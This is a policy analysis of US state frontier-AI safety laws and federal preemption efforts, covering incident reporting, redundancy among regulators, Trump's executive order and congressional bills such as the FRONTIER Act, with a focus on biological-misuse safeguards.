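If people die in an attack that a frontier model helped to plan, the model's developer may have to report it to up to six authorities. California's emergency office, New York's new office, and two Illinois authorities would each receive a report. The EU's AI Office might also need one, and the police or a public health agency would need one if the danger were still imminent. Any of these recipients might then pass the information on.

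| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient of an incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who else may receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
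| Security risks when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other bodies | Exempt |

New York's rule is the loosest because it does not limit which governments can receive a report. The New York State Senate's text exempts shared copies from New York's public-records law, but whether the public could obtain a copy sent to another state might depend on that state's law. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and national security interests in the information it receives.

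State laws also give the most protection to the wrong reports, at least for biology. In California and Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know can see reports on a developer's internal use of its models, and in New York only authorised staff can. None of the three laws sets such a limit for an ordinary incident report, such as one about a customer who used a model to enhance a virus.

A report sent to more offices is more likely to leak. If each of six offices had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. The harm would depend on the report's contents. In the brief report that the states require, a developer can say, without repeating the instructions, that a user got help making a flu virus spread more easily. An attacker would learn little from that sentence if it leaked.

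The danger grows when officials try to judge the safeguard properly, because a biologist may need the user's questions and the model's answers to work out why a filter failed. New York's office could require more information after an incident, and the EU's Code already calls for samples from biological tests. The states could reduce the risk by keeping their initial reports brief and letting a few cleared specialists examine the dangerous material at the company. Narayan's proposed platform would give states a secure channel for their reports, but the states would still have to decide who should open them.

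### What a second regulator would catch

The case for redundancy depends on regulators making mistakes independently. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical, so officials are likely to read the same company documents with the same questions.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with a pathogen but leaves the refusals switched on. The model declines to answer, and the system card reports a low level of risk. If the card doesn't explain how the developer ran the test, three state regulators can read it carefully and all miss the mistake, and adding a fourth who relies on the same card wouldn't help. Someone who tested the model without its refusals would be much more likely to find the mistake.

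If a company's system card visibly omits a test the company promised, a second attorney general can sue when the first is too busy or unwilling to confront a large local employer. Having several regulators therefore protects well against an official who doesn't act, but much less against a company that hides the problem in its documents.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of serious flaws can't be detected from the company's documents, and each regulator independently fails to act on 30% of the rest.

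| Who is checking | Share of serious flaws that nobody acts on |
|---|---|
| One state | 44% |
| Three states | 22% |
| Four states | 21% |
| Three states, plus a tester who finds half of the hidden flaws | 12% |

Having a second and third state review safeguards helps a great deal. After that, one independent tester helps far more than another office reading the same model card, provided that a state acts on what the tester finds.

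Whistleblowers and auditors can also give one regulator information that the others don't have. New York's act lacks the whistleblower protection that the other two laws provide, so tips are more likely to reach California or Illinois. But the regulator that receives a useful tip may not share it with the others. California's law lets officials send an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which probably means agencies in California. New York's office can share incident reports much more widely, but the act doesn't require it to. California's narrower rule limits how many people see sensitive details, but it also makes it harder for another state's attorney general to act.

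The states could benefit more from having several regulators if they shared a small technical team and kept their separate powers to sue. Five biologists working for all three states could probably examine a model more thoroughly than one or two working for each, and fewer people would need to see the dangerous material. If the team made a mistake, all three states might repeat it, so they would still need an occasional second opinion from the British institute or another outside tester.

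## Whether fragmentation justifies overriding state law

States could pool their biologists without giving up any legal powers. The Trump administration wants a far more drastic change, replacing the state AI laws it considers burdensome with one national standard. To that end, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he makes three complaints about state regulation.

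The first argument is that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. For frontier models, the patchwork consists of three nearly identical state laws, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would only have to file brief reports, and few start-ups can afford that much computing.

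Trump also complains that states force companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI-driven decisions that disadvantage protected groups. The law has nothing to do with pathogens, and Colorado has since repealed it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July that singled out the law even after the repeal.

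The remaining complaint is that states regulate conduct beyond their borders. It fits the frontier laws better, but supporters of those laws consider this reach the laws' main benefit.

The order does not mention biological risk or any other kind of catastrophe. Trump argues that fragmentation slows the industry, not that it weakens safeguards. House members who backed the order gave the Commerce Department much the same reason in a letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, warning of losing AI dominance to China. The order lists subjects that a future federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI. Officials may add "other topics", so they could protect state rules on biological misuse, but they are not required to.

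### What an executive order can do to a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and valid regulations that federal agencies issue under powers granted by Congress. A presidential instruction to federal officials does not override state law by itself. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) points out. Trump's order assigns tasks to officials, but each official needs some other source of legal power to affect a state law.

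| Tool | What it could do to a frontier safety law | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Ask a court to strike the law down | Set up by a memo of 9 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department evaluation | List the law as "onerous" and refer it to the task force | Due 11 March; no announcement by 24 April |
| Broadband funding conditions | Cost a state with a listed law some federal money | Due 11 March; no announcement by 24 April |
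| Federal Trade Commission statement | Argue that federal law overrides state rules that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | Due 11 March; no announcement by 24 April |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state rules | Due within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| Recommendation to Congress | Propose a statute that displaces the law | White House has issued a National Policy Framework for AI |

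The date of the task force memo comes from S&P Global, and the missed deadlines from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Some secondary accounts are wrong about the Commerce evaluation. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that Commerce published it on 11 March and named SB 53 as onerous. But 11 March was only the deadline, and more than six weeks later Axios reported that the evaluation was neither complete nor public. The wiki's claim is therefore no evidence that the federal government has officially condemned California's law.

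The delay matters because several of the tools depend on the list. The FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication, and the broadband conditions apply to states whose laws are on it. KPMG (2026), in an alert on the three frontier laws updated in August, still described a lawsuit under the order as a possibility.

A lawsuit would probably rest on one of two arguments. LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, expects the task force to invoke the dormant commerce clause, a court doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A state law is therefore not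 automatically invalid because it affects out-of-state companies that sell there.

The other argument is that forcing a company to publish information can violate its freedom of speech. The order tells Commerce to look for laws that do this, and the three frontier laws mostly impose disclosure duties. But if a court accepted the argument in full, a federal transparency law could be struck down for the same reason.

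Funding conditions may be the more practical way to block state laws. The order directs agencies to consider limiting certain grants to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce the targeted laws during the grant period. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law but go unenforced for that period, even though neither a court nor the legislature had suspended it.

The Trade Commission's task has little to do with biology today. It could become a problem if a state required filters, because a filter that withholds accurate instructions for making a pathogen arguably alters a truthful output.

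### Why harm from fragmentation is not enough

Even if overlapping state laws weaken biological safeguards, as critics argue, whether Congress should override those laws depends on what it puts in their place.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three state laws add 10 units of protection, while duplicated filings and confusion take away 2 units of benefit. The net benefit is 8 units. If Congress cancels the state laws and enacts nothing, that benefit falls to zero. A single federal law would avoid the duplication, so it would be an improvement if it added more than 8 units. A law worth 7 would be worse than the current arrangement, but one worth 9 would be better even though it protects people slightly less than the state laws do.

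Replacing state laws with a weaker federal law is justified only if the protection lost is no greater than the harm fragmentation causes. That harm appears modest, since the three state statutes are nearly identical. But there is also little evidence that the state laws have strengthened anyone's filters, so a federal law that did could easily improve on them.

Congress could also remove duplication without overriding state law. It could let a developer satisfy every state's incident-reporting rule with one federal report, which the three states already allow for, and Illinois could still require its audit.

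A federal floor lets states demand more than the national minimum, while a federal ceiling forbids it. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would have to accept 15 days under a ceiling.

The legal scholar William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that federal floors and ceilings carry different risks. If a federal floor is too low, other governments can set stricter rules. Under a ceiling, a mistake lasts until the federal government corrects it. A ceiling also rewards lobbying, since an industry that persuades one legislature or agency gets the rule it wants nationwide. Buzbee was writing about risk regulation in general, such as environmental and product safety rules, but his point about mistakes applies especially to AI, where rules can quickly become outdated. Congress might write a biological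 testing rule around the help that chatbots give to novices, and two years later models might be running laboratory equipment.

A federal floor leaves the patchwork of state laws in place, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks fragmentation itself does serious damage.

### What Congress has offered in exchange

Recent proposals differ widely in how much federal protection they would give in return for displacing state law.

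| Proposal | Main federal duties on frontier developers | State law displaced | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, then five in a compromise |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside review of safeguards | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model | Three years |
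| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, with federal minimum requirements for frameworks and emergency orders | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Three proposals of late 2026 | Federal evaluations; power to block dangerous models | No stronger state law | Does not apply |

The moratorium, which the Senate rejected 99–1, would have been the worst trade for biological safeguards. Its ten-year version would have stopped states from enforcing laws like SB 53 until about 2035, and Bullock describes the federal replacement as essentially nothing.

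Congress has sometimes displaced state rules without replacing them. LawAI gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting federal regulation of the same things. Congress wanted competition to set fares. But the Act did not forbid every state law about aeroplanes, whereas the moratorium was worded to forbid nearly every state law about AI. Competition is also much better at lowering fares than at strengthening biological filters, because most of the people an epidemic would harm are not the developer's customers.

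### The Great American AI Act

The June draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered much more. It would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and move it out of NIST. The Commerce Department could set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks and model cards, and licensed outside organisations would assess whether each large developer's safeguards were adequate. Bullock calls it the best federal framework anyone had publicly introduced.

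He still concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause. The draft defines "development" to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft exempts laws on "post-deployment activities", such as how a company distributes or offers an AI system.

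Biological safeguards fall on both sides of that line. A state rule that required developers to remove hazardous virology from training data, or to test a model for biological capability before release, would clearly regulate development. Rules on account checks and monitoring seem closer to regulating how a company offers its product, so they would be more likely to survive. Filters are harder to classify because a developer builds and tests them before release but runs them afterwards.

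States could not easily avoid the clause by rewording their laws. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which a federal statute barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain meat instead, but the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses' operations. California won the 2023 pork case, where no federal statute blocked its law. Courts would probably apply the reasoning of *National Meat* to AI, so they could strike down a state rule about deployed models if developers could comply only by retraining the models.

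Bullock would consider it a very reasonable compromise if Congress displaced only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting and audits, and enacted strong federal rules on the same three subjects. The draft's clause is broader. For example, it would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and the draft contains no child safety rules to replace it.

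He worries more about laws that don't exist yet. He expects AI risks to become harder to deny, so that states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Three years is a long time in this field, where only about a year separated the first strict biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI from the release of a comparably capable model that anyone could download. He also fears that a framework designed for 2026 could remain in place indefinitely, because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones.

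Others objected sooner. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brad Carson of ARI complaining that the draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

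### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which displaces state duties only on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as matching preemption to the functions the Act takes over, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it targets. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft but welcomed the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

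The federal requirements offered in exchange are substantial. For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law requires anyone outside the company to make that judgment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary could presumably require every large developer to test its models for biological capability with refusals switched off.

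The bill also covers some companies that the states leave out. It defines a "large" developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company that spent $2 billion on powerful models but earned only $100 million, because it gave most of them away, would avoid the states' heavier duties but not the federal ones.

This is close to the exchange that Bullock called reasonable, but the text takes more from the states than it gives back, in ways that matter for biology.

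The bill could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit, but the preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apparently take effect at once. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty that day, while the federal duty might not have begun until January 2028.

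Overriding state law could also leave some filter failures unreported. The federal incident rule covers these failures only if they lead to catastrophic harm, and the bill bars states from requiring developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation". A separate duty on large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models might catch some of these cases.

The ban on state incident rules also refers to any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only to general-purpose models above 10^26 operations. The federal statute might therefore override a state law that requires incident reports from the makers of a virus-design tool, even though the federal duties don't apply to them. A court could read the ban more narrowly, because the clause's heading mentions "frontier AI".

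The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. This makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will one day exceed 10^26 operations, but it does nothing about smaller models that become dangerous as training methods improve.

Finally, the preemption clause has no provision to revive the state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties. This is a realistic possibility, because Trump's own order treats some compulsory disclosure by AI companies as constitutionally suspect. Congress could fix both this and the timing problem by adding a sentence or two.

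### What would be left for the states

The FRONTIER Act would leave states more power than its critics might expect. Read literally, it would stop states from requiring developers to make disclosures, undergo audits or report incidents, but not from requiring adequate biological filters. On that reading, New York could bring back its abandoned ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm. But it could not require the developer to show its test results or let an outsider examine the filters, so the ban would be difficult to enforce before anyone got hurt. A court might also decide that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole.

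The Act would also keep several enforcers but have them all enforce a single set of rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports and could sue large developers under the federal law, for up to $1 million per violation per day. This preserves much of the protection that comes from having several regulators, because California could still sue if the US Attorney General did nothing. But once the US Attorney General sues a developer over the verification duties, no state may start its own case about the same violations, and any state case already under way has to pause. A stronger state case could therefore be delayed by a weak federal one.

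Victims would also have fewer grounds to sue. If a licensed verifier carelessly approved a weak filter and people died in the resulting attack, their families could not sue the verifier for carelessness under state or federal law. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

### The case for a ceiling

Few advocates of a federal ceiling write about biology, but their reasoning can be applied to it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review for the libertarian Cato Institute of Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must be "unifying" and preemptive to do any good, citing other digital technologies for which a patchwork of rules proved costly and confusing. A federal floor would not meet this demand, because states could still add their own differing rules.

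Another argument for overriding state law is democratic. A Texan who dislikes California's rule may have to live with it but can't vote against the legislators who wrote it. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Reason, accepts contained state experiments but says they are no longer experiments once their effects spread.

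This argument is somewhat weaker for biological misuse, because the danger also crosses state borders. If a lax rule in one state lets a developer release a poorly protected model, people in the other 49 are exposed to any resulting epidemic, and they had no vote on that rule either. These spillovers are a good reason for Congress to act, but they don't show that it should forbid a stricter state rule whose benefits also spread.

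National security is a more specific reason to override state law. The federal government holds the intelligence on what attackers are trying to do, and it has an interest in keeping hazardous test results out of a dozen offices. A federal limit on what states may collect or publish about pathogens would address this, and it could still let Illinois have an auditor check whether a company kept its promises.

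The most persuasive argument for a ceiling is that a federal law may not pass without one, which holds even if fragmentation does no harm. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan, who accepted broad preemption in exchange for serious federal duties. Insisting on a floor could therefore leave the country with no federal law. Anyone who thinks the present state laws do little for biological filters should be willing to trade them for a federal body that can judge whether those filters work.

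Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on what the federal body does. CAISI's recent loss of leaders and independence is a reason to doubt that it would do the job well. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act also mentions no funding for the new Under Secretary, whereas the June draft authorised money for CAISI. It would be prudent to end the state laws only when the federal duties begin, and to give the override an expiry date so that Congress has to review whether it worked.

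Disagreement about transparency itself has narrowed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute is a centre-right think tank, and its own Will Rinehart attacked the early RAISE bill. Bailey's reasoning also applies to preemption, because if detailed rules soon go out of date, a federal ceiling will too, unless someone has the power and the will to keep raising it.

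### Where the developers stand

OpenAI asked for federal preemption in March 2025, in its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. It wanted relief from the hundreds of AI bills then pending in the states, in return for a largely voluntary partnership with the federal government. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, it asked only for recognition of federal and EU rules. In 2026 it endorsed the Illinois audit law.

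Anthropic opposed the moratorium more strongly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban on state regulation was too blunt, and called for a federal transparency standard instead. Anthropic also endorsed the Illinois law.

Neither endorsement means that the company opposes preemption. A company can support a state law because it expects Congress to copy the text, and Moore's sources in Illinois said that the industry still most wants a single federal law. Both companies could probably tolerate a federal version of duties they already accept. A federal ceiling plainly weaker than the Illinois law would test their positions better, because supporting it would mean giving up an audit they had publicly welcomed.

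### Federal control without a statute

On 12 June 2026 the administration showed that it could act against a frontier model without any new law, when it used export-control powers to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He objects that officials seemed surprised, gave Anthropic no due process, and relied on powers that were not designed for AI and may not have been lawful to use for this purpose.

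The concern behind the June order was hacking. An official worried about a model's skill in virology could try the same approach, but an export control is badly suited to biology because Americans could also plan a biological attack. The order's terms barred only foreign nationals, and it protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone.

The episode also weakens the claim that the federal government must override state laws before it can deal with dangerous models. SB 53 was in force at the time and did not hinder the federal government, whose problem was that it had no procedure of its own.

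Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order restricting a model would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of justifying the order. If the threat were too urgent for advance notice, the Secretary could act first and explain afterwards. Other federal officials, including the president, could not use any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

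That last rule prevents improvised decisions, but it also makes suspension depend heavily on one person's judgment. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group was using a particular model to enhance a virus, and the Commerce Secretary did not believe them, no other agency could suspend the model on that ground. Buzbee saw the same weakness in ceilings, but here it occurs within the federal government.

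### A new Congress and the same president

In June 2026 the Associated Press described Congress as stalled while the states pressed ahead. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

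They would do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them with a few races still open. Many of the new members want strict AI rules. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and sees this as an opening for a modest law. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would need roughly 30 House Republicans and about a dozen Republican senators.

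The latest federal proposals, unlike earlier ones, would not override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a survey published on 4 December, describes three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which less than five months earlier would have displaced three state laws. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

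The MONITOR Act is potentially the strongest of these bills for biological safeguards, because an official could refuse to approve a model until its filters had passed a serious test. But Trump seems least likely to sign a bill of this kind. A president who wants preemption and a Congress that wants strict rules could still make a deal, and the exchange Bullock described is the obvious place to start. If they can't agree, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 as planned, and WilmerHale expects a sharp rise in new legislation in both the states and Congress.
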